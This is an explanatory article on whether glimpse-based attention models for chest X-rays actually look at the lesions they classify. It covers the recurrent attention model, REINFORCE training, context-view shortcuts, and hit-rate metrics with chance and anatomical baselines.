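# Do glimpse-based attention models in medical imaging look at the lesions they classify, and how can that be checked?

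## How a glimpse model reads a medical image and learns where to look

A glimpse model is a neural network that classifies an image from a short series of small patches instead of the whole picture. It chooses the location of each patch in turn and gives its answer after the last one. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) set out the design that most later versions follow and tested it on handwritten digits. *Learning what to look in chest X-rays with a recurrent visual attention model* (Ypsilantis and Montana, 2017) applied it to chest X-rays, the most common X-ray in the clinic. Glimpse models are appealing partly because medical images are large, and the computation a glimpse model needs does not have to grow with the size of the image. The model also produces an attention path, the ordered list of locations it visited. A doctor can view this path on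 top of the image and read it as an account of how the model reached its diagnosis. Whether that reading is sound depends on how the model works and what its training rewards.

A lung nodule is a rounded opacity of up to 3 cm. Nodules are easy to miss on a chest X-ray because it flattens the whole chest into a single projection, in which the heart, the diaphragm or a rib may lie over the lesion. In *Learning to detect chest radiographs containing pulmonary lesions using visual attention networks*, Pesce, Withey and colleagues (2017) cite studies in which up to 40% of newly diagnosed lung cancers were already present on an earlier film but went unnoticed. They trained a glimpse model on films from two London hospitals and shrank each film to 448 × 448 pixels to keep the computing manageable. If such a film is 40 cm wide, one pixel covers about 0.9 mm, so a 15 mm nodule is about 17 pixels across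 and fills roughly one nine-hundredth of the image.

The training data rarely record which pixels show the lesion. Pesce and colleagues had 430,067 exams, and a program used the radiologists' written reports to label 101,766 as normal, 23,132 as having at least one lesion and 305,169 as having some other abnormality. These are image-level labels, which record whether disease is present but not where. They are also noisy. When two radiologists labelled 4,652 of the reports by hand, they found that the program had identified 77% of the lesion reports, and that 76% of the reports it had marked as lesions were correct. To record a lesion's position, someone has to draw a rectangle around it, called a bounding box. A radiologist did this for 2,196 of the lesion films, fewer than one in ten.

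Suppose now that a trained model takes seven glimpses of the film with the nodule, that the fourth lands on the nodule, and that the answer is "lesion". It is tempting to conclude that the model found the nodule and made its diagnosis from it. That conclusion runs three questions together:

- Does the model look at the lesion, in the plain sense that it cuts a patch there?
- Does its decision depend on what it saw there?
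- Does looking there make the decision more likely to be right?

The path is direct evidence of whether the model looks at the lesion, but it doesn't show whether the answer depends on the lesion or is more accurate because of it. A model could place a patch on a nodule and still give the same answer with the nodule painted out. Its answer could also depend on the nodule without being more accurate, if the network reads nodules no more reliably than it reads the rest of the film.

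### The recurrent attention model

Mnih and colleagues called their design the recurrent attention model. It repeats one loop a fixed number of times, and the nodule film can illustrate how the loop works.

The loop starts from a fixation, a position given as a pair of coordinates. The centre of the image is (0, 0) and the top left corner is (−1, −1), so on a 448-pixel film one unit is 224 pixels. The model cuts out a small square around the fixation at full resolution, then a square twice as wide, which it shrinks to the size of the first. It stacks the two to make one glimpse. Mnih and colleagues used up to four squares, each twice as wide as the last, and Pesce and colleagues used squares of 70 and 140 pixels. The 70-pixel square covers about 2.4% of the film and easily fits a 17-pixel nodule, which shrinks to eight or nine pixels in the wider square. Both chest X-ray models take their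 first glimpse at the centre of the film, over the heart and spine, where a nodule is unlikely to be clearly visible.

Next the model encodes the glimpse. In the original version, one layer turns the pixels into 128 numbers, another turns the two coordinates into 128 numbers, and a third merges them into a vector of 256. The coordinates matter because a round shadow high in the lung is more worrying than one where a nipple or the end of a rib usually appears. Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014), in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, also combine what the model sees with where it sees it, but they multiply the two vectors element by element instead of adding them. The chest X-ray versions put two convolutional layers in front because their films came from dozens of machines and varied a good deal in brightness.

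The glimpse vector then goes into a recurrent memory. Writing gₜ for the glimpse vector at step t and hₜ for the memory after it, the update is

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, gₜ)

with the same function f at every step. The memory is a list of 256 numbers. After the fourth glimpse it holds a compressed trace of all four, and nothing else about the film.

From the memory the model computes where to go next. A linear layer, the location network, outputs two numbers μₜ, and the model draws the next fixation from a normal distribution centred on them:

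lₜ₊₁ ~ N(μₜ, σ²)

The network outputs the mean of a distribution with fixed variance σ², and the model draws each location at random from that distribution. Pesce and colleagues set the entries of the covariance matrix to 0.22. If they kept the coordinates described above, the standard deviation is 0.47, or about 105 pixels, and a location network that aimed exactly at the middle of the nodule would get that point into the sharp square on only about 7% of its draws. After training, one can always use the mean instead, or draw several paths for the same image and average the predictions, as Ba and colleagues describe in their 2014 paper. An image therefore has no single attention path until someone specifies how to produce it.

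After the last glimpse, a softmax layer computes a score for each diagnosis from the memory and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Pesce and colleagues stop after seven glimpses.

*FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) lists five parts of a glimpse model: a module that cuts the glimpse, a network that reads it, a memory, a policy that chooses the next fixation, and a module for the task. It notes that the 2014 model already had all five. Later models keep this structure and differ mostly in how each part works.

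The design worked well on digits. With 8 × 8 pixel patches from 28 × 28 pixel images, a model given one random patch misclassified 42.85% of the digits, and a model with six glimpses misclassified 1.29%. On 100 × 100 pixel images cluttered with fragments of other digits, a model with eight glimpses misclassified 10.83%, compared with 16.51% for a convolutional network with about as many parameters. In the example paths that Mnih and colleagues print, the glimpses move to the digit and stay around it, though the researchers had not given the model the digit's position.

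Two features of that result should lower expectations for hospital use. A single random patch was enough to identify the digit 57% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so a fair amount of the accuracy came without any search. Mnih and colleagues also scattered the fragments at random, so only the digit predicted the label, and a model that learned to find what predicted the label also learned to find the digit. On a chest film, something other than the lesion may predict the label.

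### Hard and soft attention

Picking patches and ignoring the rest is hard attention. Most networks that people describe as "using attention" do something else, soft attention, in which the network processes the whole image and gives each part a weight. Xu, Ba and colleagues put the two side by side in *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), a paper on writing captions for photographs, and Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision*, give the formulas. Let a₁ to aₙ be the features of n places in the image, and let α₁ to αₙ be weights that add up to one. Soft attention passes on the weighted average

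z = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ

and hard attention treats the same weights as probabilities, draws one place i, and passes on z = aᵢ alone.

Strict hard attention helps explain a diagnosis because it guarantees that pixels outside every patch did not influence the answer, whatever the network has learned. If all seven glimpses miss the nodule, including their wide squares, the decision did not use the nodule. Soft attention gives no such guarantee. A place with a weight of 0.01 still contributes, so a heatmap of the weights shows only differences of degree.

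A glimpse path can prove that the model did not use a region, but not that it used one. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *EVA*, call these paths "an auditable record of what evidence was requested", which is accurate because the model may not use all the evidence it requests. Ba, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models*, go further and count it as a gain in interpretability that the places a model looks at reveal which signals it relies on. Those places limit which signals the model could have used, but they don't identify the ones it did use. Harvey, Teng and Wood (2019), in *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training*, are more careful. They expect such paths to lead people to trust these systems more, but leave it as an open research question whether this level of interpretability justifies the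 trust.

Even the one-way guarantee needs to be checked for each model, because some systems with fixations do not crop the image. Hassler and colleagues describe FoveaTer, which runs the full image through a shallow convolutional network and then blurs the resulting features that lie away from the fixation. Harvey and colleagues point out that Saccader, a related model, also needs a convolutional network over the entire image to select its glimpses. In such models, features from a patch far from the nodule, or the choice of where to look, may already reflect the nodule.

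### Why the choice of a place needs its own training rule

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation. The training program computes the error in the network's answer, then works backwards through the network to find how a slight change in each weight would change that error. For this to work, every step from a weight to the error must be smooth.

In a glimpse model, the chain of derivatives breaks at the crop. If the fixation moves by 0.001, about a fifth of a pixel, the crop returns the same pixels and the answer stays the same, so the derivative is zero. A slightly larger move shifts the patch by a whole pixel, and the derivative does not exist at that jump. The location network can't learn from either case. The random draw also breaks the chain, because it means the fixation is not a fixed function of the network's output.

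Some models make the crop differentiable by interpolating between pixels, so that the patch can move smoothly. The derivative then describes the effect of moving the patch slightly, which is useful if the patch already touches the edge of the nodule but nearly useless if the patch is on plain lung 200 pixels away. Hassler and colleagues report that these smooth versions have become less common because researchers find it easier to optimise policies that draw their fixations at random.

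The model is therefore trained in two ways. The parts that read the patches, remember and classify learn by ordinary backpropagation from the image-level label. The location network learns by trial and error. It samples a path, receives a reward R of 1 if the final classification matches the label and 0 if it does not, and uses the reward to adjust the probability of choosing that path again.

The rule for shifting the odds is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The aim is to raise the expected reward J, which is the sum, over every path the model might take, of the probability p of that path times its reward:

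J = Σ p(path) R(path)

The location network's weights enter through p. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, which gives

∇J = Σ p(path) R(path) ∇ log p(path)

This is an average over the paths that the model takes anyway, so there is no need to enumerate them. The training program runs the model on M paths and takes the mean:

∇J ≈ (1/M) Σ Σ (R − b) ∇ log π(lₜ)

The sums run over the M paths and the steps t of each path, and π(lₜ) is the probability density the policy assigned to the position it drew. The formula doesn't require a derivative of R, so it can be computed without differentiating through the crop.

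The term b is a baseline, the reward that the model expected. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It does not change the gradient on average, because the mean of ∇ log π over the policy's own draws is zero. Without the baseline, right answers would raise the odds of the sampled glimpse locations, but wrong answers would never lower them. Mnih and colleagues train b together with the rest of the model, by reducing the squared difference between b and the actual reward.

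A single update in numbers makes the rule easier to judge. Take only the horizontal coordinate, and treat the mean itself as the quantity to adjust. For a normal distribution the gradient of the log-density with respect to the mean is

(l − μ) / σ²

In this example, the mean is 0, the centre of the film, and the variance is 0.05. The draw is 0.3, which is 67 pixels to the right of the centre, so the gradient is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6. With a baseline of 0.5, R − b is 0.5 after a correct diagnosis and −0.5 after a wrong one, so the update is 0.5 × 6 = 3 or −0.5 × 6 = −3. With a step size of 0.01, the mean moves about seven pixels, to 0.03 after a correct diagnosis or to −0.03 after a wrong one. The table also shows the same draw later in training, when the model is right nine times out of ten and the baseline has risen to 0.9.

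| Baseline b | Reward R | R − b | Update to the mean | New mean at step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −3 | −0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −5.4 | −0.054 |

This calculation uses only the sampled position, the mean, the variance and whether the diagnosis was correct, not the content of the patch. After a wrong answer, the mean moves left because the draw had landed to the right, even though there was no sign of anything on the left. In a real model, the same weights produce the mean for every film, so one lucky or unlucky draw on one patient slightly shifts where the model looks for others.

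The lower rows are especially relevant to lesions. Once the model classifies most films correctly, by whatever means, a correct answer barely changes the policy. If the memory already determines the diagnosis before the next glimpse, and the baseline accurately predicts the resulting reward, R − b is close to zero wherever that glimpse lands. As accuracy rises, training therefore does less to improve where the model looks, even if the model hasn't found the lesion.

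### One reward for the whole path

The model receives a single reward at the end, and every drawn fixation in the path gets the same R − b. Suppose the seven glimpses on the nodule film go to the centre, a shoulder, the heart, the nodule, the diaphragm, the top of the other lung and a black corner outside the body, and the diagnosis is correct. The first position was fixed, so the update makes the other six more likely on films that leave the memory in a similar state. This includes the glimpse at the black corner, which may be reinforced more than the one at the nodule because the gradient (l − μ) / σ² is larger for draws that fell far from the mean.

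Over enough paths, the credit given to useless glimpses should average out, because a glimpse that makes no difference comes before right and wrong answers alike. REINFORCE is unbiased in this sense and does not teach useless fixations as such. The difficulty is how much noise has to cancel. In an invented but plausible example, an untrained policy touches the nodule on 10 paths out of 100, and the diagnosis is then right 90% of the time. On the other 90 paths, the model guesses and is right half the time. Of the 54 rewarded paths, 45 never touched the nodule. A path through the nodule still earns, on average, 0.36 more than the overall mean of 0.54, and a path that misses it earns 0.04 less, but this signal is very noisy. With seven glimpses per path, it is diluted further because fixations that had nothing to do with the outcome share the credit.

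Harvey and colleagues trained the 2014 design on photographs of faces, using five glimpses of 16 × 16 pixels on images of 224 × 224. They trained a separate model for each of forty yes-or-no attributes. The models trained only on labels learned where to put the first glimpse, which is the same place on every image because the model has seen nothing yet. They did not learn to direct the later glimpses, which were spread almost uniformly across the picture, but their accuracy still averaged 86.7%. When Harvey and colleagues supplied good glimpse sequences for 600 images per attribute, the later glimpses settled on sensible parts of the face, training took about a seventh as many iterations, and accuracy rose to 87.1%. Some attributes, such as baldness, are rare enough that always answering "no" scores well, so the 86.7% somewhat overstates how well the label-trained models recognised the attributes.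 Still, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points when the models looked in very different places, so good accuracy is poor evidence of a good location policy.

There are better ways to hand out credit. Hassler and colleagues let their model make a prediction after every glimpse, and reward each fixation with the drop in error that it brought:

rₜ = (error before the fixation) − (error after it)

If the error on the nodule film goes from 0.69 to 0.68 after the glimpse at the shoulder and from 0.68 to 0.20 after the glimpse at the nodule, the first glimpse gets a reward of 0.01 and the second gets 0.48. On natural images and digits, policies trained this way picked more informative places than hand-made rules did, and models trained together with such a policy beat models trained on random places. Some models still use a shared reward. Pan and colleagues use a single 0 or 1 for the final answer, with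 a baseline and REINFORCE. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) describes a model with twelve fixations per image that also learns by REINFORCE, so that successful classifications reinforce the sampling that led to them.

In both schemes, even the one with finer credit, the reward depends on how the predicted label compares with the recorded label, not on where the lesion is. Ba and colleagues state in the wake-sleep paper that there are no labels for where to attend, and that the best places are those that most robustly lead the model to the correct category. The reward is the same whichever place helps the model predict the label. On many films that place will be the nodule. It may also be a second sign of the same disease elsewhere in the chest, which a radiologist would accept as evidence, or a drain or pacemaker, if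 these are more common in patients with lesions than in patients with normal films. The policy is also trained on the normal films, which have no lesion to look at and no particular place that is the right one.

Ba and colleagues also note in the same paper that a location the model never visits never earns a reward. If the policy settles early on the middle of the chest, the model may therefore not learn to look at nodules at the edge of the lung. Meanwhile, the classifier trains on the locations the policy selects and becomes better at reading those. The most direct remedy is to reward the model for looking at the lesion, which Pesce and colleagues did by adding a bonus for fixations inside a bounding box.

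### When the whole image is available too

A model whose first glimpse is a 140-pixel window at the centre of the film has little information about where to look next. Giving it a context view first, a small, blurred version of the whole image, can help. Ba and colleagues added one in 2014. On images with two digits among distracting noise, their model's error rate was 7% without the context view and 5% with it, compared with 9% for the original design.

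The context view helps, but the same paper warns that it also offers a "short cut". Their wake-sleep paper a year later describes this as a local optimum in which the network learns to predict the label from the low-resolution input, "disregarding attention completely". The two training rules explain how this happens. The blurred image reaches the classifier through smooth layers, so backpropagation can train the classifier to use it from the start. The patches at that stage come from more or less random places and seldom help, so the classifier comes to rely on the blurred image. After that, the answer hardly changes with the locations of the glimpses, so the reward hardly changes with them either, and REINFORCE passes the location network mostly noise. The locations stay poor, so the classifier doesn't learn to use the patches, and neither network can improve alone. The model still produces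 attention paths, which look no different from those of a model that uses its glimpses.

How much a blurred film shows depends on the disease. At 64 × 64 pixels, the 17-pixel nodule is between two and three pixels wide and may well disappear. A mass of 8 cm, a large heart or a chest half full of fluid will still be visible. Pesce and colleagues include masses as well as nodules in their lesion class, so a model with a context view could classify the large lesions correctly without any glimpse and still have no way to classify the small ones, where the glimpses were supposed to help.

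Ba and colleagues use a two-layer memory to keep the classifier from reading the blurred context image directly. The patches enter the first layer, which is the only layer the classifier reads. The context image enters the second layer, which also receives the first layer's output and computes the next fixation. No information flows back from the second layer to the first, so the blurred image can affect the classifier only by influencing where the model looks. However, each glimpse vector includes the coordinates of its fixation, which the second layer computed using the blurred image, so the fixation locations alone could in principle convey the diagnosis to the classifier.

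Later models have not always kept the two apart, and the coarse overview has become more popular. Hassler and colleagues report that recent systems do better when they get global information before the details: AdaGlimpse learned by itself to begin with an overview, and AdaptiveNN is designed to receive a low-resolution version of the full image. An overview can make a model's path harder to interpret. According to *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026), the low-resolution surroundings contributed most to FoveaTer's accuracy, which makes it hard to judge whether its fixations were any good. A better feature extractor can have the same effect without an overview. Pan and colleagues warn that it raises accuracy but weakens the need for informative glimpses, to the point where the policy may collapse.

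The two chest X-ray models have no separate context view, and their classifiers receive only the patches and their coordinates. The wide square is the closest they have to an overview. Seven 140-pixel squares without overlap would cover, at half resolution, 68% of a 448-pixel film.

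## How to measure whether fixations fall on lesions

An expert has marked the lesion and the locations of the model's patches are known, so whether the model looks at the lesion can be checked geometrically, but the result depends on what counts as a hit. Suppose a lesion has a bounding box of 40 × 40 pixels, and one fixation lies 50 pixels to the right of the box's centre, at the same height. The fixation is outside the box, which ends 20 pixels from its centre. The sharp 70-pixel patch overlaps the rightmost 5 pixels of the box, or an eighth of its area. The wide 140-pixel patch covers the whole box at half resolution. This glimpse is a clear miss if the rule uses the fixation point, a marginal hit if it uses the sharp patch, and a complete hit if it uses the wide patch.

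### Rules for a hit

The strictest of the common rules requires the fixation to lie inside the box. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) lists it as the centre-hit criterion for object detection. It favours paths that go to the middle of a lesion, and it is much easier to satisfy on a large lesion than on a small one. It also rejects glimpses that show the whole lesion sharply. A 17-pixel nodule fits entirely inside the sharp patch when the fixation is within about 26 pixels of its centre in each direction, an area nearly ten times that of the nodule's box. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, adds that the rule has no threshold to tighten or loosen. A maximum distance between centres is adjustable, but it ignores overlap and works badly for structures that are long and thin or in several pieces.

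A looser rule counts a hit when the sharp patch touches the box anywhere. This reflects that the model receives an area rather than a point, but a single shared pixel is enough, and the corner of a box is often normal tissue. *Metrics reloaded* recommends an any-overlap rule only where the reference is an exact outline. Applying the rule to the wide patch makes it looser still, because the path scores a hit even when a small nodule at the patch's edge reaches the network as a few blurred pixels.

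The wide-patch rule is still the right one for showing that the model did not see the lesion, because under strict hard attention we can rule out a region only if every patch, including the wide ones, missed it. Claiming that the model had a good view of the lesion requires a stricter rule.

Requiring the patch to cover a minimum share of the lesion comes closer to measuring "a good view". *A Comparison of Object Detection and Phrase Grounding Models* (2025) uses such a measure, the containment ratio, to compare abnormalities on chest X-rays with the regions where radiologists looked. The ratio is the overlap divided by the area of the abnormality's box. It favours large windows, because it is 1 whenever the viewed region contains the whole box, however much else is in view. With a fixed window size, it penalises large lesions. An 8 cm mass is about 90 pixels across on a 448-pixel film, and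 a sharp patch can cover at most 60% of its box, so even a patch centred on the mass would fail a 75% threshold.

These choices change published scores. *Sources of performance variability in deep learning-based polyp detection* (2022) scored the same predictions of polyps, growths on the bowel wall, under several rules. Rules that require only a point inside the reference gave higher scores than box overlap at most thresholds. Pesce and colleagues count a box as found when at least one glimpse overlaps it, but do not state whether overlap with the wide window counts.

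### Summing up a whole path

The hit rate is the share of marked lesions that at least one glimpse reaches. Because only the best glimpse in each path counts, the rate rises with the number of glimpses even if the model learns nothing about where to look. If the policy samples its fixations at random, the rate also rises when researchers draw several paths per image and keep the best one. Researchers who report a hit rate therefore need to state the number of glimpses and how they produced the paths.

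The share of fixations on the lesion takes the whole path into account, so it distinguishes a model that returns to the nodule four times from one that lands on it once. However, it penalises searching, which any reader has to do before finding a lesion. It also gives 100% to a path that stays on one nodule for all seven glimpses and misses a second nodule. If the first glimpse is always at the centre and the lesion is elsewhere, a seven-glimpse path can score at most six sevenths.

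The number of glimpses up to the first hit measures how efficiently the model searches. Its average is misleading if it leaves out the misses. For example, a model that finds one lesion in ten, always on its second glimpse, would have an average of two. A curve showing the share of all lesions reached after one glimpse, two glimpses and so on avoids this problem.

The number of glimpses a model needs can be compared with the number people need. In *AttentionMNIST*, Baruah, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) asked 382 participants to recognise handwritten characters by clicking to reveal one small patch at a time. Participants needed an average of 4.2 patches for a digit, 4.7 for a capital letter and 4.9 for a small letter. Under the same conditions, the recurrent attention model needed slightly fewer for digits (3.7) but many more for capital letters (8.5) and small letters (7.6). The human figures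 make people look slightly better than they were, because Baruah and colleagues discarded the responses of participants who still had the wrong answer at the end. The figures also measure steps to recognition, whereas a model may reach a lesion several steps before recognising it, or never recognise it.

Researchers who study heatmaps mostly use the pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced. It counts a hit if the pixel that the heatmap marks as most important lies on the labelled object, and the score is the fraction of attempts that hit. The original version widened each object by 15 pixels on every side to allow for coarse heatmaps. For a lesion 40 pixels wide, that margin would triple the target area. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) and other work on chest X-rays use the same idea under the name "hit rate", which is easy to confuse with the hit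 rate of a path. A path of seven glimpses has seven attempts to hit the lesion, while a heatmap has only one, so a fair comparison can use either seven well-separated peaks from the heatmap or one fixation of the path chosen in advance, such as the last.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes an energy-based variant that divides the sum of the heatmap's values inside the box by their sum over the whole image. This ratio is the heatmap equivalent of the share of fixations on the lesion.

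None of these scores measures whether the diagnosis is correct. The original pointing game gives the method the correct label in advance, so that classification errors don't count. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) compares two networks for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Both had an AUC (the probability that the network ranks a diseased film above a healthy one) of 0.84, but the heatmap's hit rate was 0.11 for the ordinary network and 0.58 for a version adjusted to keep its heatmap inside the expert's outline. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) argues that misses may be the most informative cases, because they suggest that the classifier is using an unexpected part of the image. For the same reason, it is worth examining correct diagnoses where the model's fixations never landed on the lesion.

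### How often chance produces a hit

A fixation path chosen without using the patient's film will still cross some lesions by chance. The worked example below is an original geometric calculation, not a result from any of the studies. It assumes a 448 × 448 pixel film, a 40 × 40 pixel lesion box and seven fixations drawn uniformly at random, with patches of 70 and 140 pixels. It ignores the edges of the film, which slightly lower the chance of crossing a lesion near them.

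For each rule, count the positions at which a fixation would score. A fixation lies in the box at 40 × 40 = 1,600 positions. The sharp patch reaches 35 pixels to each side of its fixation, so it touches the box from anywhere in a square of 40 + 70 = 110 pixels, which is 12,100 positions. For the wide patch, the square is 180 pixels across and holds 32,400. Dividing by the 200,704 pixels of the film gives the chance p that one glimpse scores, and the chance that at least one of seven does is

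1 − (1 − p)⁷

For the sharp patch, p is 6.0% and the result is 35%. The table also includes a rule that half the box must lie inside a single sharp patch.

| Rule | Positions that score | One glimpse | Seven random glimpses | First at centre, six random | First at centre, six random within the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation in the box | 1,600 | 0.8% | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| Half the box in a sharp patch | 4,280 | 2.1% | 14% | 12% | 29% |
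| Sharp patch touches the box | 12,100 | 6.0% | 35% | 31% | 64% |
| Wide patch touches the box | 32,400 | 16.1% | 71% | 65% | 88% |

The chance hit rate ranges from 5% to 71% for the same lesion and the same random path, purely because of the rule.

The last two columns start the path at the centre of the film, as the chest X-ray models do, and place the lesion out of reach of that first glimpse. Only six glimpses are left to find it, so the hit rate expected by chance falls a little. If the first glimpse does reach the lesion, the hit rate is 100% wherever the later glimpses land. The central wide patch touches every 40-pixel box whose centre is within 90 pixels of the middle of the film in each direction, or about 8 cm if the film is 40 cm wide. Much of the inner part of both lungs lies in that square. A careful evaluation would leave the first glimpse out of the count, since its position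 is preset.

Restricting random glimpses to the lungs raises the chance level much further, because the same number of glimpses falls on a smaller area. The last column treats the lungs as two rectangles, each 130 pixels wide and 300 high, which together make up 39% of the film, with the lesion in the middle of one of them. With six random glimpses inside these rectangles, a sharp patch touches the lesion 64% of the time. The lungs are in roughly the same place on every chest film, so a policy can learn to look there without recognising a nodule. Pesce and colleagues report hit rates of 55% without box training and 82% with it. If their lesions were of this size, the chance level for those rates could be anywhere from about a third to nearly nine tenths, depending on the window and the policy.

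### Stronger baselines

A uniformly random path is too easy to beat. Even in everyday photographs, always pointing at the centre does well. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, it scored 69.5% on one collection of photographs and 27.7% on a harder one, compared with 85.1% and 53.8% for the best heatmap. On a subset of the first collection with smaller objects and at least one distracting object, the centre's score fell to 42.6%. Medical images are more uniform than photographs because radiographers position every patient in much the same way, which should make a fixed guess more effective.

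One such guess applies the model's average path over all patients to every patient. It shows how much of the hit rate comes from looking at the same places in every patient. But averaging the coordinates can make this guess too easy to beat. If the third fixation is in the left lung for half the patients and in the right lung for the other half, its average position is on the spine, where it hits almost nothing. It is safer to draw fixations from a map of how often the model visits each place at each step.

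Another baseline tests each lesion against a path from a different patient. The researcher runs the model on patient A, scores the path against patient B's lesion, and repeats this over many random pairings. The swapped path has the same number of glimpses, the same spacing and the same preference for the lungs as the real one, but it doesn't depend on patient B's film. If the real paths reach 70% of lesions and the swapped ones 65%, only five percentage points depend on the individual film. The paired patients should have the same disease and the same type of view, since otherwise the difference might show only that the model moves differently on diseased films or on films of bedridden patients.

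A map of where lesions usually occur is harder to beat, because it uses boxes drawn by experts, which are not available to a model trained only on labels. One can use the training patients' boxes to find the seven fixed positions that would hit the most lesions, then apply those positions to every test film. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran an equivalent test for heatmaps in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They averaged all the training boxes for pneumonia into one map and compared it with eight heatmap methods, using a localisation score from 0 to 1. The average map scored 0.465, better than seven of the eight methods. The best method scored 0.519, and a detector trained on the boxes scored 0.596. For pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), the average map scored 0.142 and was significantly worse than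 only one of the eight methods.

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, used a control that changes only the position of a prediction. Qiu drew a box around the hottest part of each heatmap, then moved a box of the same size to a shifted place, a random place and the centre of the film, and kept the most successful of the three for each finding. With one standard heatmap method, the model's own boxes matched 49% of the expert boxes under a loose overlap rule, averaged over eight findings, while the relocated boxes matched 39%. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box succeeded every time. On the seven other findings, the two standard methods beat their relocated boxes on only two to four. Qiu also scored radiologists in the same way against other radiologists on a second dataset. They beat their relocated boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings,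 so the test can be passed.

A raw hit rate can be high on large lesions without any real signal, and it can also understate a real signal on small ones. In Qiu's results, one heatmap method matched only 13% of the nodules, but the model's box did better than the relocated box on every nodule where the two gave different results.

If a glimpse model's paths beat random paths but not borrowed ones, the model has learned where lesions tend to be, or simply where lungs are. If they beat borrowed paths but not the lesion map, the model responds to the individual film but searches less effectively than a fixed list of likely places. Only a model that beats the lesion map finds lesions better than prior knowledge of anatomy and disease does.

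### The normalised score

Once there is a baseline, a hit rate can be placed on a scale between the baseline and some good reference:

normalised score = (score − random) / (reference − random)

A score of 0 means no better than random and 1 means as good as the reference. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025) uses this formula to compare the fixations of its model, AdaptiveNN, with those of people looking freely at photographs. The target is the average gaze map of about 60 viewers, random fixations define 0, and the expected result of a single viewer defines 1. AdaptiveNN scored above 1. Averaging smooths away each viewer's quirks, so a model that fixates on the most popular spots can match the map better than a typical viewer does. A score above 1 therefore doesn't mean that the model's gaze is more humanlike than a person's.

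Arun and colleagues' pneumonia results show how much a normalised score depends on the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the best heatmap method achieved 0.519 / 0.596, or 87% of the trained detector's score. With the average map as the baseline, it achieved (0.519 − 0.465) / (0.596 − 0.465), or 41%. The effect can be larger for a glimpse model. Suppose that its sharp patches touch 60% of lesions, and that a radiologist allowed the same number of glimpses would touch 90%. If the baseline is a uniformly random path, which touches 35%, the normalised score is 0.45. If the baseline is random glimpses within the lungs, which touch 64%, the score is −0.15. The score also becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the reference. If the baseline is 88% and the reference is 95%, an error of 3.5 percentage points in the hit rate shifts the normalised score by 0.5.

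Radiologists' gaze is a poor substitute for marks on the lesion itself. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) measured how well the gaze maps of different radiologists agreed on 91 chest X-rays. The correlation was 0.632, but it fell to 0.028 on a shuffled version of the score, which discounts places that radiologists look at on any chest X-ray. Nearly all of the agreement therefore came from how radiologists read chest X-rays in general, and a model could match their gaze closely by copying that routine.

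The link between gaze and disease may be closer on other images. In *Visual Attention Analysis of Pathologists Examining Whole Slide Images of Prostate Cancer*, Chakraborty, Ma and colleagues (2022) recorded which parts of five tissue slides 13 pathologists viewed, and compared these with tumour regions outlined by one specialist. The correlation averaged 0.714 and ranged from 0.473 to 0.877 across slides. This is a rough guide to how closely expert viewing follows a tumour, because the study had only five slides and no chance baseline.

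### Limits of the expert marks

A bounding box is larger than the lesion in it. A perfectly round nodule fills 79% of its box, and a thin diagonal band of collapsed lung fills far less, so a fixation can fall inside the box but on healthy tissue. Pesce and colleagues note that the longest side of the box gives only an upper limit on a lesion's size. Outlines that follow the lesion's edge avoid this problem, but they take longer to draw and are rarer.

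Readers also disagree about where a lesion ends. CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, has outlines from two separate groups of radiologists given the same instructions. Qiu found that the typical outline covered 19% of the image in one group and 12% in the other. At least one of seven random fixations would land inside an outline of the larger size 78% of the time and inside one of the smaller size 57% of the time, so the choice of readers changes the chance hit rate by about 20 percentage points. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) treats the agreement between the two groups as a ceiling on performance, and that ceiling is below 100%. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that the single point radiologists chose as most representative of a finding fell inside the other group's outline for 88.8% of findings. Many datasets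 offer no way to measure this disagreement. In ChestX-ray14, a widely used public collection, one radiologist drew each box after seeing the name of the finding that a program had extracted from the report, so the box may partly reflect where the radiologist expected the finding to be.

Bounding boxes are not useful for some diseases. Fluid throughout both lungs, or pneumonia spread over several lobes, can cover so much of the image that almost any path of glimpses hits it. An enlarged heart sits where the first glimpse always lands. Hit rates for such findings should be reported separately from those for nodules, because the easy findings would raise a combined average.

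The annotated films of Pesce and colleagues contain 3,253 lesions, about three for every two films. When a film has more than one lesion, the share of lesions reached and the share of patients with at least one lesion reached have different chance levels. For example, if a film has two 40-pixel lesions far apart, seven random sharp patches touch a given lesion 35% of the time and at least one of the two 59% of the time. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) adapts the pointing game to images with several targets. It divides the image into 49 squares and takes them in order of their importance in the heatmap until every target has a hit. The score is the share of those squares that were hits. Applied to a path, the same rule would lower the score for each glimpse that misses before the model has found all the lesions.

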